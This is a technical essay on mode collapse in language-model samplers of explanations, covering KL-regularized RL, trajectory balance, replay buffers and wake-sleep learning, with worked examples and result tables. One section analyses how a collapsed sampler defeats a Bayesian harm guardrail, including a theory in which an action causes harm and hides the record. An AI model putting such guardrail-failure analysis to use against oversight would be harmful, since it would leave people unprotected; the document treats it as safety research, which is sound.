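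Language models trained by reinforcement learning often suffer mode collapse, in which their outputs narrow to one kind of answer. The usual explanation is that reverse KL is mode-seeking, but GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target distribution is usually the cause, because common settings give it only one peak. They accept the usual explanation for simple families of distributions, such as a single bell curve. But a language model can represent very complicated distributions, so fully minimizing either forward or reverse KL brings it close to its target.

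The three-source example shows how. Lowering β raises each likelihood to the power 1/β, which exaggerates the differences between explanations.

| β | Claim is false, in the target | "True, copied", in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 52.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 98.9% |
| 0.001 | practically 0% | practically 100% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, even a perfectly optimized sampler would lose every minority hypothesis, with either direction of KL. Even a temporarily low β could hurt. Kim and colleagues describe a common trick for text models that gradually raises β from 0 to 1. This would first drive the sampler toward one explanation, then rely on the weak pull to bring back the others. Lowering β from a large value to 1 seems safer, because the sampler would start close to the prior, where every explanation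 has a probability of 25%.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that the best policy gives nonzero probability to every output that the reference allows. This result holds for every row of the table, including the last, but a probability of one in a million is too small to be useful to a guardrail.

GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that equal rewards leave the reference's ratios unchanged. Suppose we replaced the joint-score reward with a grader that only checked whether an explanation could have produced the text. All four explanations would pass, so the best sampler would keep them in their starting proportions.

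To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. Equal rewards should have preserved that preference, but training seems to have amplified it. The target therefore can't fully explain the result, unless the original model's preference was already extreme.

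In the conference version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues nevertheless say that the objective causes collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". d'Aliberti and colleagues put more weight on the algorithm. In their analysis, rewards that are the same for every correct answer don't favor any one of them, but an answer with a small early lead is drawn and reinforced more often, so its lead grows. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts, and only if it is tuned. The ELBO already includes a counterweight of the right size, because its reward contains −log q(z | x), which grows as the sampler becomes less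 likely to draw an explanation. With β fixed at 1, the likely remaining causes of lost hypotheses are simple samplers, bad starting points and few draws.

Some researchers still defend the usual account. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame reverse KL for the collapse they see under GRPO, a standard method that compares answers within a group of draws. Their replacement, which approximates forward KL within each group, raised solution quality on hard optimization problems from 40.1% to 43.9% of the best known. But in their derivation, GRPO corresponds to letting the counterpart of β go to zero, which gives the target a single peak, whereas their method uses a positive value. The comparison therefore changes both the target and the divergence. Their method also can't bring back an answer that no longer appears in any group. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that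 researchers have neglected other divergences as a way to preserve diversity.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by changing only the direction of the penalty. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reverse KL gave better results in mathematics, and the paper suggests that forward KL kept the outputs more varied than mathematics requires. So the direction seems to matter in practice, although GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding a forward-KL penalty to a reward doesn't turn the whole objective into forward KL. The result also isn't a reason to use reverse KL for a truth sampler, whose answers have to vary by exactly the right amount.

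Whatever the cause, the narrowing is large. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark of problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph. It uses a program to recognize which solution a model has found. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three methods in five domains, and the variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22.

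They also tested seven frontier models without further training. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly at the third difficulty level, but eight attempts at the same graph produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even 512 attempts missed many known solutions. Repeating one correct colouring isn't a mistake, because the model wasn't asked for a random one. But a sampler initialised from such a model would probably start near one explanation.

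Most remedies in this literature aim at variety, so a sampler needs modified versions of them. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all good outputs become equally probable, and d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each solution and rehearse them all equally. Without weights, either remedy could push "false, independent" toward 25% in the three-source example, where the correct figure is 0.5%. Training would have to weight each stored explanation in proportion to its joint score.

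### Why the lost explanation is often "repeated and false"

Reverse KL does not favour true claims over false ones. It can drop any explanation that has a small share of the posterior or of the sampler's early draws. If the prior probability of the claim is 0.1 instead of 0.5, "false, copied" becomes the leading explanation at 56.5%, and a sampler that kept only its best explanation would call the claim false every time. That would also be wrong, because the claim still has a 41.2% chance of being true.

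But most claims in ordinary text are plausible, and when many sources repeat a plausible claim, "true" is the most probable explanation. Nearly all the remaining probability is on "false, copied", the one explanation the sampler can't drop without returning to the assertion-truth shortcut. "False, copied" also takes more words to express than "it is true", because the sampler has to describe an origin, an error and the copying. A sampler that writes English therefore has more chances to make it improbable.

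The consequences are worst when many decisions rely on the same sampler. Across 1,000 claims like the one in the example, about 137 would be false, and the collapsed sampler would report none of them as false. It would be equally confident about all 1,000, so its answers wouldn't show which ones to check. *Generative Flow Networks* similarly notes that several causal models can explain the same data equally well and still disagree about what an action will do, so picking one arbitrarily can lead to unsafe decisions, especially when data are scarce.

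### A harm bound that needs minority theories

Some safety proposals rely on minority hypotheses directly. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how a guardrail could limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. If several theories fit the data and one of them is correct, following the majority can mean ignoring the one that correctly predicts harm. A more cautious rule is to use the highest risk that any of these theories predicts, because the true risk can't be higher than that.

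The method ranks theories by posterior probability to decide which are credible. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. If the true theory has nonzero prior probability and α is less than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list however much data arrives, so the highest harm probability under any listed theory is at least as high as the true one. This result holds even if the data aren't independent.

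Suppose again that the claim is "this procedure is safe", that the procedure causes harm exactly when the claim is false, and that the theories are the four explanations. Each has a prior of 0.25, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. With α = 0.01, the list is as follows.

| Theory | Share of itself and those above | On the list? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, copied | 100% | yes | no |
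| True, independent | 39.0% | yes | no |
| False, copied | 13.2% | yes | yes |
| False, independent | 0.5% | no | yes |

Under the exact posterior, the guardrail blocks the procedure because of the theory "false, copied". If the probabilities come from the collapsed sampler instead, the list contains only the two theories in which the claim is true. The highest harm probability is then zero, so the guardrail allows the procedure. The theorem is still correct, but it applies to the exact posterior, not to the collapsed sampler's probabilities.

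The rule can be far too cautious. Here it treats harm as certain, although the exact probability is 13.7%. Bengio and colleagues measured the trade-off between rejecting too many actions and allowing harm in a simulated game with ten options, in which an explosion ended the episode if a reward exceeded a threshold. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0 and allowed frequent explosions when α was close to 1. The game had only 1,024 possible reward rules, so the posterior could be computed exactly, and the experiment doesn't show how a learned sampler would affect the bound. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the list of credible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

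One of their cases closely resembles the assertion-truth shortcut. The harm variable means that harm has occurred in one theory and that somebody has recorded harm in another. The two theories make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so data can't separate them, and their relative probability stays at its prior value. If "recorded" takes three bits fewer to describe, "occurred" keeps only 11% of their combined probability. A sampler that dropped "occurred" would lose only 0.118 nats, but it could no longer warn about an action that causes harm and hides the record. The bound is meant to keep both theories on the list, at least until the recording first fails.

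Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for a learned estimator's errors. Multiplying its harm estimates by a safety factor might help if they were only somewhat low, but the collapsed sampler's estimate is zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any factor.

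## Training with trajectory balance

Training with reverse KL can correct only the explanations the sampler proposes, so an explanation it rarely proposes stays rare for a long time. Trajectory balance is a loss with the same target, the world model's posterior, but it can use explanations from any source.

### Building an explanation step by step

The loss comes from work on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an object through a series of small choices and is trained to make the probability of each finished object proportional to a positive score, usually called the reward. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for the object with the highest reward. For a truth sampler, the object is an explanation and the reward is its joint score, p(z, x), so sampling in proportion to the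 reward is the same as sampling from the posterior.

The name comes from a comparison with water in pipes. In the three-source example, 0.380 units of water, the sum of the four joint scores, enter at the top. If the sampler first decides whether the sources copied, 0.250 units should flow to "copied" and 0.130 to "independent". The 0.250 units then divide, with 0.200 going to "true" and 0.050 to "false". So the sampler should choose "copied" 65.8% of the time and then "false" in 20% of those cases, which gives "false, copied" its 13.2%.

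The network has to learn these proportions without computing the flow through each pipe, which is a sum over everything below it. Earlier GFlowNet losses compared the flows on either side of each step. Whitammer and colleagues found that, with these losses, information about the final score travels back slowly through a long series of choices. Trajectory balance instead compares the whole series with the final score at once.

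### The loss and its residuals

For a text x and an explanation z, the loss is

L(z, x) = [log Z(x) + log q(z | x) − log p(z, x)]².

Z(x) is the normalizer, a number learned for each text alongside the sampler. The quantity in the brackets is the residual. It is negative if the sampler gives the explanation too little probability for the current value of Z(x), and positive if it gives too much.

If the residual is zero for every explanation, then q(z | x) = p(z, x) / Z(x). The sampler's probabilities add up to 1, so Z(x) must equal p(x), the sum of the joint scores, and the sampler must equal the posterior. The table shows the residuals for a sampler that gives each of the four explanations a probability of 25%, with Z(x) at its correct value of 0.380.

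| Explanation | Z(x) × q | Joint score | Residual | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, independent | 0.095 | 0.128 | −0.30 | 0.09 |
| False, independent | 0.095 | 0.002 | 3.86 | 14.91 |
| True, copied | 0.095 | 0.200 | −0.74 | 0.55 |
| False, copied | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The average loss is about 4.0, and nearly all of it comes from "false, independent", which has 25% when it should have 0.5%.

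The general form of the loss has one more term, for objects that a sampler can build in several ways. A sampler that can list hidden facts in any order can build an explanation with two facts in two ways and one with three facts in six. Without the extra term, it would produce the longer explanation three times too often relative to the shorter one. A sampler that writes English from left to right can produce each string in only one way, so the term drops out. Two paraphrases of the same explanation are still different strings, though, and their joint scores have to add up to that explanation's score.

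### The same gradient as reverse KL

To update the sampler, training takes an explanation that somebody or something has drawn and moves the parameters so as to lower its loss. The slope of the loss is 2 × residual × ∇ log q(z | x), where ∇ stands for the rate of change as the parameters change. If the sampler itself supplies the explanations, the average slope is

2 Σ q(z | x) × [log Z(x) + log q(z | x) − log p(z, x)] × ∇ log q(z | x).

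The slope of the reverse KL is

Σ q(z | x) × [log q(z | x) − log p(z | x)] × ∇ log q(z | x) + Σ q(z | x) × ∇ log q(z | x).

The last sum is zero because its terms are the changes in each explanation's probability, and the probabilities always add up to 1. For the same reason, adding a constant to the brackets doesn't change the average slope. The brackets in the two formulas differ only by a constant, since log p(z | x) is log p(z, x) minus log p(x). The average slope of trajectory balance is therefore twice that of reverse KL.

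*GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) proves this for GFlowNets in general. It also notes that the normalizer here acts like the mean reward that engineers subtract in reinforcement learning to reduce noise.

A sampler that trains only on its own draws gains little from trajectory balance except steadier updates. If it models truth and copying separately, it still converges to a 9.0% chance that the claim is false, as it does under reverse KL. An engineer might as well use a policy-gradient method in this case. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) develops one that makes its estimates directly from the current sampler's draws and relies less on a normalizer that has to be right for every explanation at once.

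The result assumes that training treats the draws as fixed when it computes the gradient. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) shows that the full gradient has a second term, which lowers the average loss by making the sampler less likely to draw explanations with large residuals. Standard GFlowNet training leaves this term out.

### Zero loss with two explanations missing

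Even without that term, the average loss can be low because the sampler doesn't draw the explanations it gets wrong. The collapsed sampler keeps only the two explanations in which the claim is true and gives them probabilities of 0.390 and 0.610. Suppose the learned normalizer is 0.328 instead of 0.380. Then 0.328 × 0.390 = 0.128 and 0.328 × 0.610 = 0.200, which are the joint scores of the two explanations, so every draw has zero loss and training changes nothing.

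Training also leads the normalizer to this value. For a given sampler, the best log Z(x) makes the residuals average zero over the draws, so it equals the ELBO. The collapsed sampler's ELBO is −1.115, which gives a Z(x) of e^−1.115, or 0.328. An engineer who doesn't know p(x) can't tell that 0.328 is too low.

A real network rarely gives an explanation a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it gives "false, copied" a probability of 0.0001. The residual for that explanation is then −7.3 and its loss is 54, but it adds only 0.005 to the average loss because the sampler draws it so rarely. The chance that it comes up in 1,000 draws is 9.5%, so an engineer watching the training log would usually see a loss very close to zero.

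*Generative Flow Networks* derives bounds on how far a trained sampler can be from its target, but these bounds depend on the largest error over all possible sequences of choices, including those that never come up in training. A low average error on the sampler's own draws doesn't limit that largest error, so it doesn't guarantee that the sampler is close to its target.

Many implementations estimate Z(x) from a group of draws for the same text instead of learning it. They average log [p(z, x) / q(z | x)] over the group and use the result as log Z(x). This makes the loss the same as Mishra and colleagues' self-consistency loss, which the collapsed sampler already minimizes.

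### Drawing explanations from elsewhere

Changing which explanations are used in training avoids this problem. The correctness proof in Whitammer and colleagues' original paper holds for draws from any distribution that gives every explanation nonzero probability. If the loss reaches zero on every explanation, the sampler equals the posterior, however often each explanation was drawn.

Suppose 10% of the draws come uniformly from the four explanations, and the rest come from a sampler that gives "false, copied" a probability of 0.0001. That explanation now appears about 25 times in 1,000 draws. Its contribution to the average loss rises from 0.005 to 1.3, and each appearance strongly raises the probability the sampler gives it.

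Reverse KL can also use outside draws, but each draw needs an importance weight, which is the sampler's probability for the explanation divided by the probability with which it was drawn. For "false, copied" the weight is 0.0001 / 0.025 = 0.004. Multiplying by this weight makes the push toward the explanation as weak as it was without outside draws, so the extra draws bring almost no benefit. Trajectory balance uses outside draws without weights, so it no longer follows the reverse-KL gradient and can recover an explanation the sampler has almost stopped drawing.

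In their paper on variational inference, Whitammer and colleagues tested this on a problem similar to the one a world model poses. They generated 100 observations from a random network of causes and effects, then trained samplers to draw possible networks in proportion to their joint scores. With up to five variables, there are about 29,000 possible networks, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the exact posterior, which treats both distributions alike and is zero when they match.

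| Training | 3 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, exploratory draws | 0.0000004 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, own draws | 0.022 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, own draws | 0.022 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, exploratory draws with importance weights | 0.014 | 0.656 |

The second and third rows are close, as expected from their shared gradient. Exploratory draws made trajectory balance about 500 times more accurate with five variables, while importance weights made reverse KL worse. This is strong evidence because it compares the samplers with the exact answer. However, each sampler had to learn the posterior for only one dataset, while a truth sampler has to learn a different one for every text.

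The test also used networks that could represent the posterior well. When a sampler can't, the answer it learns depends on which draws it is trained on. For example, when the sampler that answers separately for truth and copying is trained with trajectory balance entirely on uniform draws, it gives equal weight to the odds of truth with copying (4 to 1) and without it (64 to 1). Averaging these on the log scale gives 16 to 1, so the sampler reports a 5.9% chance that the claim is false. The correct chance is 13.7%, and training the sampler on its own draws gets closer, at 9.0%, so more exploration doesn't always improve the result.

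We can draw explanations uniformly here only because there are four of them. A random string of English words is almost never an explanation, so engineers get candidate explanations from other sources.

Tempering flattens the sampler's probabilities before drawing. For example, taking the square root of each probability and rescaling raises "false, copied" from 0.0001 to about 0.007, or about seven appearances in 1,000 draws. This helps if the sampler still gives the explanation some probability. A sampler that writes English has to choose several unlikely words in a row to produce such an explanation, so tempering may not be enough.

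A replay buffer stores earlier draws for reuse, so one rare, useful draw can contribute to many updates. But it matters which draws the buffer keeps. If it has room for two explanations per text and keeps those with the highest joint scores, it discards "false, copied" and keeps the two in which the claim is true. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports that language models trained as GFlowNets collapse in practice, and attributes this partly to repeated training on a narrow set of stored outputs. Many of the collapsed outputs share nearly the same opening words. A truth sampler that always began with "The report is accurate because" would lose every explanation in which the claim is false.

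An engineer can also seed the buffer with known explanations. For instance, whenever several sources agree, a program could add "they copied one origin, and it was wrong". Seeds don't need to appear in the right proportions, because the joint scores determine how much probability each should get. In supervised training, by contrast, a sampler learns the proportions in its examples, so a batch with equal numbers of all four explanations would teach it to give each one 25%. Seeding is probably the most direct way to protect a minority hypothesis that somebody has already thought of, but it doesn't protect those nobody has thought of.

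Other methods try to direct exploration better. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows that a sampler that explores by adding a few random choices to its own draws can keep returning to regions it already fits well, while still misrepresenting other likely regions. Dall'Antonia and colleagues use the sign of the residual to draw an explanation more often if it has too little probability. They leave explanations with too much probability alone, since drawing them more often would increase the excess. They prove that this keeps the same target in a simplified setting. Their method would make "false, copied", which has a residual of −7.3, much more likely to be drawn, but training can compute that residual only after something has proposed the explanation.

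### A language model in the role of world model

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test with language models, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its largest model had only 6 billion parameters. The hidden fact in this test is the reasoning that connects a question to its answer. A fixed language model scores each piece of reasoning by the probability it gives to the question, reasoning and answer together. A copy of that model learns to sample reasoning in proportion to these scores.

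Hu and colleagues used an objective related to trajectory balance that applies the same kind of comparison to every stretch of the reasoning as well as to the whole. They drew training samples from the current sampler, a tempered version of it and a replay buffer.

In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues checked the frequencies directly by prompting GPT-J, a 2021 model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. Its answers were far from uniform, with a KL divergence of 3.37 from the target. GFlowNet tuning reduced the divergence to about 0.0001. They also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that maximizes reward. After PPO training, the model gave valid numbers, but the distribution was still badly skewed because every valid number earned the same reward.

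The main experiment used addition and subtraction. The model could use a calculator that handled two numbers at a time, so it had to break each problem into steps. The training data consisted of 1,000 questions with answers and 50 demonstrations with worked steps, which seeded the replay buffer. Training problems had three or four numbers, and the test also included problems with five.

| Training | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
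|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet tuning, 50 seeds | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| GFlowNet tuning, 10 seeds | 58.6% | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| GFlowNet tuning, no seeds | 22.6% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Supervised tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |

People usually cite the comparison between the first row and the last two, where the differences are large. But without seeds, GFlowNet tuning did worse than PPO. Hu and colleagues suggest that good reasoning is very hard to find without examples. The objective could match scores only for reasoning that came up in training, and most of the good reasoning came from the seeds.

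When the model had to classify sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective, the better method depended on the number of labelled examples. With 10 examples, GFlowNet tuning reached 71.4% and supervised tuning 64.3%. With 50, supervised tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7% against 87.7%.

### Which reasoning the score favours

These accuracies would be evidence of good posterior sampling if the scores favoured correct reasoning, but the scores favour incorrect reasoning on the arithmetic problems that Hu and colleagues list. Given "1 − 9 + 8", the PPO-trained model wrote "1 − 9 − 8", which calculates nothing and gets a sign wrong. Its log score is −13.17. The GFlowNet-trained model wrote the correct steps, 1 − 9 = −8 and −8 + 8 = 0, which have a log score of −27.75. The scoring model therefore gives the incorrect string a score about two million times as high as that of the correct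 steps.

In conference slides with the same title, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024) print the question as "1 − 9 − 8", with correct steps that end in −16, and give the same two scores. In that version, the higher-scoring string repeats the question. One of the two versions presumably has a typing error, but the string without working scores higher in both. The string without working also scores higher for the two other problems in the paper, by factors of about 11,000 and 900.

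Hu and colleagues blame PPO's failure on this poor score. They argue that GFlowNet tuning is robust to a poor score because it matches the whole distribution instead of settling on one peak. This is hard to accept for the listed problems, because a sampler that matched the scores exactly would write the useless string about two million times as often as the correct steps. The trained model must therefore be accurate on such problems partly because it did not reach its target. Most likely, the seeds kept training close to the correct steps, so the useless strings seldom came up. This happened to help with arithmetic, but it means that better exploration could have made the model worse.

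The slides list the assumption that the base language model is a "good" world model as a limitation, and the paper adds that the method improves inference but not the model's knowledge. Hu and colleagues had already found this assumption too generous in two tasks. No pretrained model they tried gave plausible short stories a high probability, so they first tuned the scoring model on a collection of stories. For arithmetic, they scored each problem with three worked examples in front of it, which improved the scores "to some extent".

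For a truth sampler, the assumption would be much stronger. A language model's score for an explanation depends on how likely people are to write that explanation next to the text. If three outlets report a popular myth, people who discuss the reports may write "this is true" far more often than "all three copied a mistaken origin", even if the second is more probable. A sampler trained on those scores would learn the scoring model's assertion-truth shortcut. Seeding the sampler with the missing explanation wouldn't help, because the explanation's score would be too low. The targets here also come from a model's posterior, but that model learned from ordinary text.

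### Larger models since 2025

Later work has used trajectory balance on much larger language models, mostly to improve reasoning. The target is usually the same as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but these projects reward correct answers or human preference instead of how well an explanation fits a text.

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that trajectory balance can learn from samples that didn't come from the current model. Copies of the model on most of the processors keep generating answers and adding them to a shared buffer, while one processor trains the model on the buffer. On school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way reached accuracy comparable to the best competing method's almost 50 times faster.

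The draws still couldn't be too old. When Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model to summarize posts, it won 82% of comparisons when half of its training examples came from the most recent batch of draws, but 67% when 40% did. They also warn that choosing only high-reward answers from the buffer can cause mode collapse, so their system sometimes chooses answers without regard to reward.

Faster search didn't always bring more variety. Bartoldson and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write prompts that provoke toxic replies, and measured how much the prompts differed. Their system scored 0.42 with four processors and 0.49 with 64, while a slower GFlowNet on one processor scored 0.65. With a larger model, their system scored 0.35 and the slower GFlowNet 0.32. All the searching copies are recent versions of the same model, so if that model hardly ever generates "false, copied", adding copies increases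 how often it is found only in proportion to the number of draws.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the loss to longer reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% after PPO and 38.3% after GRPO. A language model rated FlowRL's solutions almost twice as diverse as PPO's. Zhu and colleagues derive their loss from reverse KL, so the extra variety fits GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that the target distribution matters more than the direction of the divergence. The diversity rating doesn't show that each kind of solution appeared with the right frequency, which a truth sampler needs.

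FlowRL's results also qualify the claim that trajectory balance needs no importance weights. FlowRL reuses answers from slightly older versions of the model and multiplies each loss by a weight that it keeps close to 1. Without the weights, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 35.6% to 26.7%. The target is correct without the weights, but they seem to help in a short training run.

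Researchers disagree about whether to learn the normalizer. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced FlowRL's normalizer network with random numbers, and average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. In training logs from FlowRL, the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. *GFlowRL* therefore estimates the normalizer from each group of answers, and trains models of up to 235 billion parameters this way. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) adapts trajectory balance to language models that write by filling in masked words. It keeps a learned normalizer and argues that this is needed to absorb differences between prompts.

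The random-number result makes sense because the normalizer has no effect on the average update when the draws come from the sampler itself, as the comparison with reverse KL shows. The normalizer does affect the average update for seeded explanations. If it is far too high, "false, copied" can have a positive residual even though its probability is too low, and training then lowers that probability further. A truth sampler that depends on seeds therefore needs a reasonable estimate of Z(x), and a group made up only of its own draws may put it at 0.328 or less. Liu and colleagues also cap unusually large residuals to keep training stable. A lost explanation has one of the largest residuals, so the cap would slow its recovery.

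Long explanations can also produce very large residuals, because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its words. FlowRL divides the log-probabilities of the model and the reference by the number of words, but not the reward. Suppose an engineer did the same in the three-source example, with the prior as the reference, the log-likelihood as the reward, and ten words in every explanation. The balanced sampler's probabilities would then be proportional to p(z) × p(x | z)¹⁰. This is the same target as reinforcement learning with a β of 0.1, so even perfect training would lose every explanation in which the claim is false.

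Leaving the length uncorrected can also cause problems when the target isn't the plain posterior. *PowerFlow* (2026) reports that ordinary trajectory balance quickly collapsed to very short answers when the target was a sharpened version of a language model's own distribution, because every extra word lowers an answer's probability. It fixes this with a target that accounts for length, which is reasonable for chat but would change a truth sampler's probabilities. For the sampler, it is safer to divide the entire residual, including log Z(x), by the length. This makes the updates for long explanations smaller, and the residual is still zero exactly where the sampler matches the posterior.

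## What happens when the world model and the sampler learn together

So far the world model has stayed fixed while the sampler learned from it. The sampler's mistakes therefore don't affect the world model, and an engineer can correct them by training a better sampler. But the world model also needs training, and the data never include its hidden facts. The usual solution is to fill them in with the sampler's guesses. The sampler's mistakes then become training data for the world model, which in turn sets the sampler's next targets.

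### Expectation-maximization and the wake phase

Expectation-maximization, or EM, is the standard way to fit a model with hidden facts. Its goal is maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that give the observed texts the highest total log p(x). It alternates between two steps:

1. The E-step computes the posterior over explanations for each text, using the current parameters.
2. The M-step treats those explanations as if somebody had observed them, each weighted by its posterior probability, and chooses the parameters that fit the completed records best.

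In a model of sources and claims, the M-step is just counting. If sources assert 80% of the true claims in the completed records, the M-step sets the probability that a source asserts a true claim to 0.8.

EM with an exact posterior never lowers the likelihood. The log-likelihood equals the ELBO plus the reverse KL between the sampler and the posterior. The E-step makes that KL zero, so the ELBO equals the log-likelihood. The M-step then raises the ELBO, or leaves it unchanged, and the new log-likelihood can't be below the new ELBO. (EM can still stop at a set of parameters that is only the best in its neighbourhood.)

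The wake phase of wake-sleep is an M-step that uses the sampler's draws in place of draws from the exact posterior. It still raises the ELBO on average, but the likelihood can now fall, because the update can also raise the ELBO by moving the world model's posterior toward the sampler's distribution.

The sleep phase isn't guaranteed to raise the ELBO, because that requires lowering reverse KL on real texts, and the sleep phase lowers forward KL on simulated ones. A sleep step can therefore undo part of the wake step's gain in the ELBO, and no single quantity is guaranteed to improve in both phases. The two phases together amount to EM only if the sampler matches the posterior on every real text before each wake phase.

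Bornschein and Bengio describe the wake phase's gradient as biased because it averages over the sampler's draws, while the exact gradient of log p(x) averages over the posterior. Their importance weights reduce this bias, which disappears as the number of draws grows. On handwritten digits, reweighting with several draws lowered the information needed to describe a new image from 116.3 to 103.1 nats for a model with one hidden layer, and from 106.9 to 93.4 nats with two. So the bias in ordinary wake-sleep can be large even on a simple task.

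### One source per claim

Suppose each claim has one source and half the claims are true. The world model has to learn one number, the source's reliability r, which is both the probability that the source asserts a true claim and the probability that it stays silent about a false one. The actual value of r is 0.80. The sampler answers "true" if the source asserts the claim and "false" otherwise.

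The wake phase uses 1,000 claims, about 500 of which the source asserts. In the completed records, every asserted claim is true and every other claim is false, so the source has made no mistakes and the M-step sets r to 1. In the next sleep phase, the model simulates claims with a perfectly reliable source, so every asserted claim is true. The sampler gets a perfect score for the answers it was already giving, and training leaves both networks unchanged.

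The real data can't correct r either. As with sources that all copy one origin, every value of r predicts the same texts, in which half the claims are asserted. Exact EM would leave r at its starting value, since a model with r = 0.80 infers that 80% of asserted claims are true, and refitting r to those inferences gives 0.80 again.

If something nudged the sampler to answer "true" for only 99% of asserted claims and "false" for only 99% of the others, r would move to 0.99 and stay there. Nothing pushes the system toward the shortcut or away from it, so the shortcut is stable only in the sense that an undisturbed system stays there.

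However, chance does move r toward 0 or 1. If the sampler draws one answer per claim, the refitted r differs slightly from the old one, and the next sleep phase trains the sampler to match the new value. The same mathematics describes genetic drift, in which chance alone eventually eliminates one of two variants of a gene. Starting from 0.80, r has an 80% probability of ending at 1 and a 20% probability of ending at 0, where the model has swapped the meanings of "true" and "false". Once r reaches either value, it can't leave. With 1,000 claims per round, this takes about 1,000 rounds on average.

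Independent checks break the loop. Suppose someone checks ten of the 1,000 claims and finds that the source was right about eight. Starting from the shortcut, the next M-step gives r = (990 + 8) / 1,000 = 0.998. The sleep phase then simulates a few false assertions, and the sampler learns that they occur. Each round closes about 1% of the remaining gap between r and 0.80, so halving the gap takes 69 rounds. This requires the sampler to keep learning from the simulations. If it kept answering "true" for every unchecked assertion, r would stay at 0.998.

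### Three independent sources

With three independent sources per claim, the data contain evidence about reliability, because sources that make more mistakes disagree more often. If each source has a reliability of 0.80, all three assert the claim or all three stay silent for 52% of claims, and they split two to one for the other 48%.

The table shows how often the sources appear to be right in records completed by a sampler that always sides with the majority, compared with records completed by drawing from the exact posterior.

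| | Share of claims | Sources right, majority sampler | Sources right, exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three alike | 52% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Two against one | 48% | 66.7% | 60% |
| Estimated reliability | | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The majority sampler never draws the case where two sources are wrong together, so the M-step estimates 0.84. More data or more rounds won't change this as long as the sampler always draws the majority's answer. If it drew the minority's answer half as often as it should, the error would be smaller, and the estimate would settle at about 0.82.

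A value of 0.84 implies that all three sources act alike for 59.7% of claims, which contradicts the real data. The wake phase still moves to 0.84 because the ELBO is 0.016 nats per claim higher there than at 0.80. The log-likelihood is 0.012 lower, but the reverse KL, which the ELBO subtracts, is 0.028 lower. The world model therefore predicts the text less well, while its posterior is closer to the sampler's distribution.

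Exact posterior sampling soon corrects the error. Starting from 0.84, successive rounds of EM give 0.811, 0.803 and 0.801. A sleep phase would also help, because the majority is sometimes wrong in the simulated claims, but only if the wake phase then samples from the sampler's probabilities. Always taking the sampler's most probable answer, to save computation or reduce noise, recreates the majority sampler, however well the network has learned.

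### How a world model unlearns copying

The collapsed sampler from the running example does more harm than the majority sampler. Suppose the world model starts with the correct values, 0.80 for reliability and 50% for the probability of copying, and continues to learn both from real claims. The sampler keeps only explanations in which the claim is true when all three sources assert it, and only those in which it is false when all three are silent. Its answers are otherwise exact, including when the sources disagree, and it updates them whenever the model changes.

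| Round | Probability of copying | Reliability | Claim is false, by the model's exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.80 | 13.7% |
| 1 | 46% | 0.86 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 28% | 0.89 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 17% | 0.90 | 2.2% |
| Limit | 0% | 0.91 | 0.09% |

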